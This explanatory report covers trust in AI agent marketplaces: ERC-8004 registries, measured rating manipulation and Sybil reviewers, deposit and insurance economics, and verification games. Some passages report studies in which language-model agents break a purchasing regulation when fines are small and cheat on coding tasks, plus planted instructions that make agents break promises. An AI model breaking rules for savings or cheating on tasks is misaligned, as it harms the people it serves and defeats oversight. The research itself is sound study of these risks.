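The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token, which points to a registration file. In that file, the owner lists the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other agents can reach it, such as a link to its A2A agent card. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a revised draft, acknowledges that a reader can verify whose file it is but not whether its claims are true, as with a signed agent card.

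The token is the same type as a digital collectible, so its owner can sell it. A dishonest owner can therefore take over a record that a careful one built up, and the agent's number stays the same. The blockchain records the transfer, but a buyer has to know to look for it.

The reputation registry holds the ratings. A client rates an agent by submitting a number from its wallet, an account that anyone can create for free and control with a secret key. The client can add a link to a longer report and up to two tags, labels for what the number measures. It can later revoke the rating, and anyone can attach a response, such as a seller's proof that it gave a refund. The registry offers a function that averages an agent's ratings, rather than storing a score for each agent. Whoever calls the function has to list the reviewers whose ratings should count, and can restrict the average to one tag.

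The rules on who may rate an agent have loosened. The revised draft required a seller that accepted a job to sign a permission before the client could rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the version now running accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and its authorised operators.

The permission stopped strangers from complaining about jobs they had never ordered, but owners could still praise their own agents by granting permission to invented buyers. It also gave the seller some power over honest critics, because the seller could set it to expire before a wrong payment date was discovered. Without the permission, honest clients can complain freely, but competitors can also invent complaints.

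The validation registry is for checking individual jobs. The seller's owner names a validator and supplies the job's inputs and outputs, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a proof or a TEE's attestation. Because the seller's owner chooses the validator, the buyer also has to decide whether to trust the validator.

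Little is known about how this third registry works in practice. Xiong and colleagues observed no deployment of it on the main networks up to mid-May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. The available measurements therefore cover identities and ratings.

### Many names and few working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected the entries on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

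| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents are little more than entries in a registry. On Ethereum, 53% never had a link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file, but most agents there use the same template, which describes a trading agent. Across the three networks, 49,187 agents use that description.

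An empty entry is not necessarily a sign of fraud, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out later. One account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Still, a buyer who searches the registry for an agent to read contracts has to discard most of the results before ratings become relevant.

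OB-David measured Ethereum separately, up to 9 June, and found that 95% of 34,338 agents had no client ratings. Xiong and colleagues found a similar share a few weeks earlier, when 1,559 of 32,343 agents had ratings. In OB-David's count, 1,473 agents had ratings from one client and only 35 had ratings from more than four. If each client counts once, at most 35 agents on Ethereum could have had the five good reports that the buyer in the $200 job needs, even including reports on other kinds of work.

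OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rate one another. Most ratings come from ordinary wallets with no registered agent attached. OB-David thinks this suggests that people use the system more than agents do, although agents can operate ordinary wallets too. A commenter on the post asks whether agents might be judging one another off the blockchain. OB-David agrees that this could matter a good deal, particularly on Ethereum, where transaction fees are high, and points to the heavier activity on Base.

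Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for using the average rating to decide which agents to trust, and they conclude that the registry currently meets none of them. The ratings have to measure the same thing on the same scale. A small number of hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average to any value they like. Each rating has to reflect a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent. Finally, manipulating the average has to cost more than it brings in.

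### Ratings on different scales

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and reviewers choose their own tags. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers who use the registry, gives examples in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both recorded as 560. A slow seller and a successful one could therefore have the same rating, even though a higher number is worse for response time and better for revenue.

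Suppose the contract seller has three ratings. One client gave it 5 stars out of 5, another entered a 1 to confirm that the seller's service was reachable, and a third recorded revenue of $1,660. The average is about 555, which has no meaning.

The rating data mix different units and scales. Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100 on Base, of which 730 were revenue figures. Filtering by tag would keep the revenue figures out of an average of star ratings, but reviewers also use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, yet at least a quarter are 86 or higher. Some reviewers evidently rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

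Even on a consistent scale, reputation scores would often measure the wrong thing for the buyer. Uptime and response time indicate whether a seller's service responds, but not whether its answers are correct. An agent that always returned invented payment dates within half a second would score well on both.

Xiong and colleagues compared agents registered on several networks and found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different networks. A proposal called *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would give each agent one identity and one combined score across networks. The combined score would save the buyer from searching each network separately, but the ratings behind it would have the same problems unless somebody first converted them to a common scale and removed the false ones.

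### Moving the average with one rating

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m. They add up to nm. After one more rating, v, the average is

(nm + v) / (n + 1).

An attacker who wants this to equal a target τ sets it equal to τ and solves for v:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If a seller has nine ratings averaging 95, a competitor can bring the average down to 50 with a single rating of −355 (10 × 50 − 9 × 95). The owner of a poor seller with nine ratings averaging 40 can raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 540. The registry accepts both ratings because its limits are plus and minus 10³⁸.

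A long record gives an agent hardly any protection against a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study by Xiong and colleagues has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

The obvious remedy is to ignore anything outside a range such as 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several ratings at the maximum, M. With k of them, the average becomes (nm + kM) / (n + k), and reaching τ takes

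k ≥ n(τ − m) / (M − τ).

A seller with nine ratings averaging 80 needs nine ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, and a seller with 900 ratings averaging 80 needs 900. With a cap on ratings, longer records therefore take more high ratings to improve, but most records in the registry are short. Rated agents have an average of two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each network needs only one maximal rating to reach an average of 90.

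Lowering a good average is easier than raising a mediocre one, because a zero is much further from 90 than 100 is. If a seller has 100 ratings, its owner needs 50 more ratings of 100 to raise the average from 85 to 90, while a competitor needs only six zeros to lower it from 95 to below 90.

The attacker doesn't need many identities for this, because the registry lets one reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

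The beta formula would limit the effect of each rating, but a buyer would first have to decide how many reports to accept from each reviewer and use the registry's numbers to classify jobs as good or bad.

### Ratings without a job behind them

One rating on Base gives an agent 100 points, with the tags "standards-compliant" and "interoperable". Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page of an online tool for browsing the registry, shows the attached comment, which praises the agent's "safer cross-contract collaboration". Neither the comment nor the tags mention a job, a payment or a result, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer was a satisfied client.

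Xiong and colleagues examined the longer reports attached to ratings of AI agents. Clients can cite a payment or a task in these reports, but 95.4% of the reports on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain cited neither.

Honest clients might not bother to cite their payments, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay online services per request. They looked for transfers of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in the form that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a transfer, and they had submitted 5.1% of the ratings.

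A reviewer passes this check after paying any agent, even one it never rated. But a client that paid by card or with an ordinary transfer, or used a free service, would fail it despite having dealt with the agent. The result is therefore good evidence that most of the ratings can't be confirmed on the blockchain, but weaker evidence that most of the reviewers were never clients.

Citing a payment also proves little by itself, because the registry does not check it, so a reviewer can enter somebody else's payment or make one up. Xiong and colleagues recommend confirming that the reviewer paid the rated agent's wallet before posting the rating. This works for direct payments to a wallet that belongs to one agent, but it is harder when several agents share a wallet or when the money passes through an escrow service, which holds the payment until the seller delivers. On Base, the escrow service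 behind nearly all of the cited x402 payments receives the money for every job at one address, so the payment alone does not identify the seller.

### The price of a false rating

Submitting a rating costs only the network's transaction fee, which has a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating is enough to raise the median agent's average to 90, so these are also the median costs of raising it that far.

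In a marketplace with a $20 identity fee and a 5% commission, the seller's owner would pay $170 to fake the five good reports needed for the $200 job. On Base, five ratings from five new wallets cost less than two cents, plus small fees for registering the seller and funding the wallets. If one buyer believes those ratings and pays $200 for an invented table, the owner keeps nearly all of it.

Xiong and colleagues compared the fee for a rating, about a quarter of a cent, with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the fee. Past payments only roughly indicate what an attacker could gain, and the true totals may be higher because many payments cannot be traced. But any realistic gain would exceed the fee, so it cannot deter anyone who expects a buyer to rely on the average rating.

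The low median also suggests that few agents in the registry earn much money so far. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether manipulated ratings have led anyone to hire the wrong agent or lose money.

### Reviewers with a common funder

To estimate how many reviewers were controlled by the same person or group, Xiong and colleagues traced the first funds each reviewer's wallet received. A new wallet needs a little of the network's currency to pay fees, and someone who creates fifty wallets often funds them all from one account. If several reviewers got their first funds from the same account, directly or through another reviewer's wallet, the researchers grouped them together and flagged them as Sybils, even if they operated on different networks.

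By this method, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base belong to such groups. Removing their ratings leaves 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. A second calculation in the same version of the study puts these shares of agents at 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both calculations the share is much lower on Ethereum than on the other two chains.

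Some groups of reviewers look artificial. On Base, one operator used a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder submitted 90 ratings of just three agents, and nearly all the ratings were 100.

The method can wrongly link unrelated people, because they can share a funder too. Anyone who buys cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet may receive it from the same account as thousands of other customers. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as possible funders, since these are often shared infrastructure, but describe no step for recognising exchanges' accounts. A platform that pays its users' first fees from an ordinary account could create the same false link.

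The funding rule can also miss a careful attacker, who could fund each wallet from a different source. Because it excludes smart contracts, it would not have caught the 80 wallets on Base. The researchers found them by tracing the operator behind the contract and examining what the wallets did.

Ratings that cite payments give some reason to suspect that reviewers were wrongly flagged. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and 92.6% of these come from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings that cite no payment or task. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a cited payment is no sign of an honest rating. But 669 of the 770 cite an identifier that leads to an actual x402 payment, and at least 612 of those come from flagged reviewers, even if every unflagged rating is among the 669. The figures don't show whether owners paid their own agents, reviewers copied identifiers from other people's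 payments, or genuine clients got their first money from the same platform.

On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowers scores by a median of 7 or 11 points, depending on the calculation, among agents that have other ratings. This is what one would expect if owners were promoting their agents. The effect is strongest among agents that offer a service, which are the ones a buyer might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, however, removing the flagged ratings raises the median score by about 10 points.

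A single funder there funded 20 wallets that submitted 21,863 ratings, almost three-quarters of the network's total. Most of those ratings were exactly 70, which is an odd score to give if the goal is to promote a seller. An automated service that rates agents in bulk might produce the same pattern. Its ratings would not be independent of one another and might be worthless, but they would not necessarily be meant to deceive.

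The flagged shares are therefore better evidence of how many reviewers share a funding source than of how many are fraudulent. The other findings do not depend on this method. Even if every flagged reviewer were innocent, the ratings would still lack a common scale, evidence of real jobs and a meaningful cost.

### What filtering can repair

The designers warned in the revised draft that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they never claimed that the average of all ratings was trustworthy. They described the registry's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expected others to build reputation systems on top of it, including systems that rate the reviewers. The requirement to list reviewers before calculating an average follows from this approach. docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for the registry, warns developers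 that leaving the list empty would expose them to Sybil attacks.

Some companies have started to build such filters. Quicknode (2026) acknowledges that the registry cannot stop someone with many new wallets. The part of its score that measures resistance to Sybil attacks gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100. Each service protects only the agents that use it. An attacker can also pass a wallet-history check by preparing wallets in advance.

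Xiong and colleagues reply that the planned defences do not yet close the gaps. There is no general system for rating reviewers, tags have no fixed meaning, and outside services rely on the same unverified ratings. They sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the study after hearing back.

The designers' defence reasonably explains what the registry is for, and a neutral store of ratings could still be useful to a buyer that knows which reviewers to believe. It would also be a suitable place to publish the endorsements that EigenTrust or a maximum-flow score needs. But if no reviewer the buyer trusts has rated the seller, filtering leaves no ratings to average, and the buyer knows no more about the seller than before.

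Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes that would make filtering easier. A list of approved tags could fix the unit and range of each measurement, and the registry could reject numbers outside the range. It could also use the median (the middle rating) instead of the average. With nine honest ratings of 95, a single rating of −355 would leave the median at 95. An attacker could still outnumber the honest reviewers, since ten false zeros from ten wallets would reduce the median to zero and cost about three cents on Base.

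They also recommend making influence more expensive, either by requiring reviewers to post a deposit that they can lose for a false review or by giving more weight to reviewers that have made larger payments. The escrow service on Base deducts fees before it passes the money to the seller, so an owner that used it to pay its own agent would lose a little money each time.

Their proposal to limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder is riskier. It would count the 80 wallets on Base as one reviewer if it also traced money through smart contracts. But unless it recognised exchanges, it could also count thousands of an exchange's unrelated customers as one reviewer. An honest client might then have almost no influence because of where it bought its currency.

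A buyer can already apply some of these ideas itself. Suppose it finds the contract seller on Base with 40 ratings and an average of 99. Thirty ratings of 100 come from ten wallets funded by the same source and cite no payments, so the buyer sets them aside. Another seven are uptime figures, which don't measure whether the dates in a table are right. The remaining three come from clients who reported a correct table and whose payments to the seller's wallet the buyer can confirm.

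The beta formula turns three good reports into an estimate of 4/5. That is below the 5/6 needed for the $200 job, so the buyer should decline at that price despite the average of 99. If it offered $100 instead, the threshold would be 3/4 and the buyer would expect to gain $60, as long as the three paying clients were not the seller's owner.

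## How large a deposit makes honest work pay?

With three confirmed clients, the buyer's estimate of the seller is 4/5, which is too low for the $200 job. The seller could make up for its short record with a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. A deposit can work on the first job between strangers, and a cheat can't get around it by changing names, because each new name requires a new deposit.

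### The basic condition

Let F be the fee, c the cost of honest work, D the deposit, and q the chance that cheating is discovered. A third party holds the fee until the outcome is clear, so an agent caught cheating loses both the fee and the deposit.

An honest seller earns F − c. A cheat skips the work, keeps the fee with probability 1 − q and loses the deposit with probability q. Honest work pays at least as well if

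F − c ≥ (1 − q)F − qD,

which simplifies to

D ≥ c/q − F.

Suppose the contracts in this batch are harder to read, so an honest table costs the seller $150 instead of $100. If the buyer's checks expose one invented table in four, the deposit has to be at least $400. With a $400 deposit, a cheat has a 75% chance of gaining $200 and a 25% chance of losing $400, for an average gain of $50, the same as the profit on honest work.

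The cheat may also have an outside gain, G, for example because a competitor of the buyer pays for a false table. It keeps this money even if the cheating comes to light, so the condition becomes

D ≥ (c + G)/q − F.

| Chance that cheating comes to light | Deposit needed | Deposit needed if a competitor pays $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $0 | $1,333 |
| 50% | $100 | $2,100 |
| 25% | $400 | $4,400 |
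| 10% | $1,300 | $11,300 |
| 5% | $2,800 | $22,800 |

At a 75% chance of detection, the risk of losing the fee is enough to make honest work pay without a deposit. Below that, halving the chance of detection more than doubles the deposit required, so better checks may be cheaper than a larger deposit. If the buyer pays in advance and cannot recover the fee, the deposit must be at least c/q, or $600 at q = 0.25.

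Researchers have measured q for some simple rules, such as whom an agent may pay or email. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on records of agents' actions. The checks caught 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation, and 79.8% after the researchers made the agents keep more structured records. The contract job would need a deposit of $36 at the first detection rate and none at the second.

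The checks also raised false alarms at rates of 6.7% and 7.4%. If honest sellers lose their money with probability e, cheating adds only q − e to that risk, and the deposit must be at least c/(q − e) − F. That raises the two minimum deposits to $64 and $7. But a wrong payment date breaks no rule about payments or emails, so the chance of detecting it is probably much lower.

### Keeping out sellers that often fail

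A deposit can also discourage a low-quality seller. If its work succeeds with probability p, and a failure is as likely to come to light as cheating, it expects to earn

F − c − (1 − p)q(F + D).

With a $400 deposit and q = 0.25, a seller with p = 0.95 earns $42.50 per job, while one with p = 0.5 loses $25. The second seller should not take the job if it intends to do the work.

It could still cheat, and an invented table earns it $50 on average. The basic condition assumes that honest work never fails, so even the better seller would make $7.50 more by cheating than by working. For a seller that sometimes fails, the deposit has to be at least c/(pq) − F, which is about $432 at p = 0.95. Cheating loses money on average only if the deposit exceeds F/q − F, or $600.

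| Average earnings per job | $400 deposit | $1,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly, p = 0.95 | $42.50 | $35 |
| Works honestly, p = 0.5 | −$25 | −$100 |
| Invents the table | $50 | −$100 |

With a $1,000 deposit, an honest seller breaks even at p = 5/6, which is also the buyer's threshold for hiring. So only sellers the buyer would want to hire have a reason to accept the job.

This works only if the seller's owner knows how good the seller is. An owner who believes p is 0.95 when it is 0.7 expects to earn $35 per job but loses $40 on average. Only 7.5% of the seller's jobs end in a detected failure, so it first loses a deposit after about thirteen jobs on average.

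Screening also depends on punishing honest mistakes. If sellers lose money only for deliberate cheating, the seller with p = 0.5 earns the same $50 per job as a perfect one. Punishing mistakes is harsher, but the buyer doesn't have to prove what the seller intended.

If the forfeited money goes to the buyer, it also reduces the buyer's risk. A bad table costs the buyer $1,000, but with a $1,000 deposit the buyer has a one-in-four chance of recovering $1,200. The average loss from a bad table falls to $700, and the threshold for hiring falls from 0.83 to 0.78. The buyer could then hire the seller with an estimate of 4/5 and expect to gain $20.

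### The cost of tying up money

An honest seller gets its deposit back but cannot use the money in the meantime. If capital costs it 10% a year, a $2,800 deposit costs about 77 cents a day and uses up the $50 profit in 65 days. Returning the deposit sooner would lower this cost, but a wrong date can take a month to cause a missed payment, and a seller that already has its deposit back can no longer lose it.

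Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli find a similar trade-off in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models sellers that can abandon a bad reputation and start again. A larger stake makes starting again less tempting but raises the cost of operating honestly, which can also change how much effort an honest seller puts into its work.

Hu and Rong note that deposits may favour wealthy agents. A seller that gets 99% of jobs right but has only $300 cannot post a $400 deposit, while a mediocre seller with a rich owner can. Growth is expensive too, because a seller handling fifty jobs at once needs $20,000 for fifty separate deposits.

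Smaller jobs need smaller deposits. If the buyer divides the work into ten batches at $20 each, the seller needs a deposit of only $40 and can reuse it after the buyer approves each batch. The checks still have to catch one bad batch in four, which may be harder when each batch contains only a few contracts.

### One deposit behind many promises

Using one deposit to back several jobs at once would save a seller capital, but it would also deter cheating less. Each invented table saves the seller $150 in work and costs it an average of $50 in forfeited fees, a gain of $100 before counting the deposit. On a single job, a one-in-four chance of losing the $400 deposit cancels that gain. On fifty simultaneous jobs, the gain rises to $5,000, but the seller can still lose only $400 in deposit.

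A shared deposit of about $5,000 would remove the gain from inventing tables. Only $100 per job is enough because a seller who invents all fifty tables is almost certain to be caught at least once. But if one failure costs the seller the whole deposit, an honest seller with p = 0.95 has a 47% chance of losing the $5,000. Its average profit on the fifty jobs falls to about $40, compared with over $2,100 with separate $400 deposits.

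Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a system that instead pays a fixed amount for each successful claim from a shared reserve. In their example, an agent's provider sets aside 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and promises 0.1 ETH to any client whose agent emails someone outside an approved list. Ten successful claims would empty the reserve. Later claims go unpaid until the provider adds money, so a provider that plans to leave has little reason to prevent further violations after the tenth.

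Blockchains have the same problem on a larger scale. Their validators, the operators that confirm transactions, each put up a stake that they lose if they break the rules. In restaking, validators pledge the same stake to several services. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) gives an example in which three validators corrupt four services, gaining 4 units and losing only 3, because they forfeit their stake once, not once per service.

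Such a network is secure only if no group of validators can corrupt a set of services worth more than the group's combined stake. Durvasula and Roughgarden also consider a sudden loss of stake, for example through a software error. If the cost of every attack exceeds its profit by a fraction γ, and a fraction ψ of all stake disappears, the total loss, including any attacks that follow, is at most (1 + 1/γ)ψ. With a 10% margin, a sudden loss of 0.1% can grow to at most 1.1%.

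A fixed margin can be expensive for small services. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) describes a network where an attacker could gain 1 unit from one service and 1,000 from another. The small service might need about a thousand times as much stake as it would alone.

Participants also cannot easily check whether a restaking network is secure. In *Elastic Restaking Networks*, Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) prove that finding a profitable attack is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every large network. They report that restaking networks held over $20 billion in deposits, and that EigenLayer, the best-known one, proposed that validators divide their stake so that no part counts twice. They argue for allowing some overlap, because in many of their examples a carefully chosen amount made the network harder to attack.

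Splitting money between identities can also weaken a penalty. In an example from *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025), an attacker owns 200 ETH but needs only 100 for the attack. It might lose all 200 if it uses one name, but only 100 if it splits the money equally between two.

A buyer hiring a stranger can avoid these calculations by requiring a deposit that backs only its job. If it accepts a shared deposit, it has to know every other job and marketplace with a claim on the money, because a seller that pledges the same $400 in ten marketplaces can cheat in all of them and lose only $400.

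### Insurance instead of a deposit

A seller without enough capital could pay an insurer a premium to post the stake, as Hu and Chen (2025) propose in *Insured Agents*. The insurer can inspect the seller's private records, and it pays the client if a claim succeeds. The seller may still put up a smaller amount of its own, called a deductible.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is stable under three conditions. The insurer's stake must cover the client's loss, the client must find it worthwhile to pursue a valid claim, and the seller's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed its gain from cheating. The insurer's stake compensates the client but doesn't directly deter the seller, because it isn't part of the third condition.

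Their proof assumes that escalating a claim always exposes cheating. If escalation exposes it only a quarter of the time, the deductible and future business in the contract job must together be worth at least $400. With a $50 deductible, the seller would need to value its future business, including its ability to get insurance, at $350 or more.

The premium also has to reflect how often the seller fails. When p is 0.95, full cover for the buyer's $1,000 loss costs at least $50 per job, the seller's entire profit. But the cover is worth the same $50 to the buyer, so the two could agree on a higher fee. If half of all sellers have a p of 0.95 and half have 0.7, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge them all $175. Good sellers then have a reason to leave, and the insurer keeps the bad ones. Hu and Chen acknowledge this problem and the risk that insured sellers may take less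 care.

Sellers that share a language model can all fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers one job for each of 1,000 sellers and charges $50 per job. At p = 0.95, it collects $50,000 and pays out about the same. If a faulty update to a shared model lowers p to 0.6, the insurer pays out $400,000. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of these correlated losses because a few companies supply most of the underlying models. It also argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars in AI cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

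Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that the insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate policies, and that specialist cover remains scarce. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot cover a general-purpose agent by itself and must instead price a particular customer's task using a record of the agent's actions. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform for finding agents, had payments and star ratings but no insurance or lending.

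*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines insurance with a deposit. In its example, a user gives an agent $10 to exchange for Canadian dollars. The agent deposits $1 and earns a $2 fee if it succeeds, and the user pays a $0.20 insurance premium. An agent that stole the $10 would lose only the fee and the deposit, even if theft were always detected, so the user's protection depends on the insurer choosing agents well. If the insurer pays out $9 after each failure, the premium covers a failure rate of about 2%.

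For jobs where the agent never handles the client's money, such as writing a report, their standard only holds back the fee until someone has checked the work. The contract job seems to be one of these. A refund would return the buyer's $200 but would not cover the other $800 of its loss.

### The owner's money and the agent's behaviour

Because the seller's owner would lose the deposit, the owner has a reason to use a better model, check the tables before delivery and protect the seller against hostile instructions. Suppose 2% of jobs contain an instruction that makes the seller return a false table. With a $1,000 deposit and q = 0.25, these attacks cost the owner an average of $6 per job, so a defence that stopped them would be worth up to that amount.

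A deposit does not restrain an attacker who has taken control of the seller, because the attacker is risking somebody else's money. Deposits even create a new reason to attack, since a dishonest client could plant an instruction that makes the agent break a promise, then claim the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues treat such claims as valid because they hold that agents should follow their rules regardless of what a client sends them.

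A saboteur may accept the loss. If a competitor gains $3,000 from disrupting the buyer's payments, the condition requires a $12,400 deposit at q = 0.25. Few honest sellers would put up that much for a $200 job, and the buyer usually doesn't know how much a saboteur stands to gain.

An agent might still behave differently if its instructions mention a penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing agent. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the models followed it every time.

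The researchers then added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine to the scenario. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so it could be off by about ten points, but the largest changes are much bigger.

Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so if an audit was certain, a $2,400 fine could deter a company interested only in money. The models that switched suppliers chose the option that saved their company money on average. A deposit that is too small could therefore make a seller agent less honest if its instructions mention the amount. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty amounts out of the instructions.

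Other pressures had larger effects. When the rule was worded as information and the fine was small, a request that mentioned an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. News that a similar company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, which suggests that publicising forfeited deposits might help.

Evidence from other settings is mixed:

- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Letting them punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but slightly lowered those of language-model agents.
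- In *Truthgate* (2026), a notice that an AI reviewer would look for cheating reduced the number of coding tasks on which Claude Sonnet cheated from 22 to 8 out of 60.
- In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), mentioning an auditor made DeepSeek and Qwen models think about detection more often when they cheated, but neither cheated less.

These experiments involved no real deposits and tested models rather than their owners. They give little reason to expect an agent to respond to a penalty as its owner would.

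### Deposits in agent systems so far

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 require agents or their developers to put up money, mostly on test networks where the currency has no real value. In AgentBond, according to its builders' posts on Ethereum's developer forum, a seller locks up its own funds before accepting work, and the client receives them if the seller fails. Bazaar (2026), a hackathon project, automatically takes a seller's bond when the buyer's agent grades the work as inadequate, which gives the buyer a reason to mark good work down. According to CoinDesk, operators on the agent platform Autonolas may also have to lock deposits that they can lose for misbehaviour.

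SkillBond asks developers of agent skills (add-ons that other agents can load) to deposit at least $25, $500 or $10,000, depending on the level of trust they want. If the contract seller made the same deposits, honest work would pay as long as the chance of detection was at least c/(F + D), which is 67% for $25, 21% for $500 and 1.5% for $10,000. The $25 deposit adds little to the threat of losing the fee, and many small sellers could not afford the $10,000 one.

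There is no standard penalty to copy from older systems. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) found that the penalties on the largest blockchains that use stakes vary considerably.

There is little public evidence of agents losing real deposits. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues processed 16 claims on Base's main network, but these were tests of their own system, not disputes between strangers. AgentChain, another project described on Ethereum's forum, normally gives observers 24 hours to challenge a result before it becomes final. That may be enough for a computation that someone can repeat immediately, but probably not for a table of payment dates.

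## Who decides that an agent has failed and loses its deposit?

A deposit deters the contract seller only if somebody can find out that its table is wrong and take the money. The buyer shouldn't decide alone, because it could reject good work and keep both the table and the deposit. The two agents can instead have others repeat the work, submit the dispute to a jury, or agree beforehand on an arbiter.

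### Repeating the computation

A committee could run the same job several times and accept the most common result. But three runs take three times as much computation as one, and the committee fails if most of its members are dishonest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one honest provider. The client gives the same computation to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee looks for the first point where their calculations differ and repeats only that part. The method at least doubles the computing, and it fails if all the providers agree on a false result.

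Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, present Truebit, a system where one provider does the work and others can challenge it. In its simplest form, the challenge game works like this:

1. The provider publishes its result, and a challenger disputes it before a deadline.
2. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the computation's state at the halfway point.
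3. The challenger compares this with its own calculation. If the fingerprints match, the first disagreement lies in the second half. Otherwise it lies in the first.
4. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains.
5. The judges carry out that step themselves, and the party that got it wrong pays. Anyone who misses a deadline along the way loses.

Halving the disputed part of a computation each round takes about log₂ n rounds for n steps, which is 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion. Splitting it into k pieces instead reduces this to about log n / log k. AgentChain's builders report on Ethereum's developer forum that their game splits it into eight and needs 11 rounds for 4 billion steps, compared with 32 for halving.

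Existing games of this kind cannot step through calculations on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a model's calculation into operators, such as the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. The models tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, and repeated halving isolated a faulty one in 11 to 13 rounds. The search took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one complete run of the model. A language model runs once for every token it generates, so a dispute over a 1,000-token text would need about ten more rounds to find the first disputed token.

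These games can expose a seller that invented the dates or substituted a cheaper model. But a seller that ran the promised model on the promised contracts would win the dispute, even if the model's output was wrong for half of them. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation, although nobody would have to repeat the job to check it.

### Why checkers stop checking

A challenge game works only if somebody checks the result. Checking costs money and earns nothing when the result is correct. If sellers never cheat, checkers have no reason to look, but once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) credits Luu and co-authors with identifying this problem in 2015 as the verifier's dilemma.

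In *opML* (2024), a checker pays C to check a result, earns R for catching a cheat, and loses L if a false result gets through. A checker that cares only about money stops checking when the chance of cheating falls below C / (R + L).

Suppose that comparing part of the seller's table with the contracts costs $20 and always exposes an invented table, and that a checker that exposes one receives the seller's $400 deposit. An outside checker that loses nothing from a bad table inspects only if sellers cheat on more than 5% of jobs. Sellers cheat only if checkers inspect fewer than 25% of jobs, because above that rate the risk of losing the deposit makes honest work more profitable. The two sides can settle at these rates, with 5% of tables invented and 25% inspected. Raising the deposit and reward to $2,000 would reduce cheating to 1% and inspections to about 7%.

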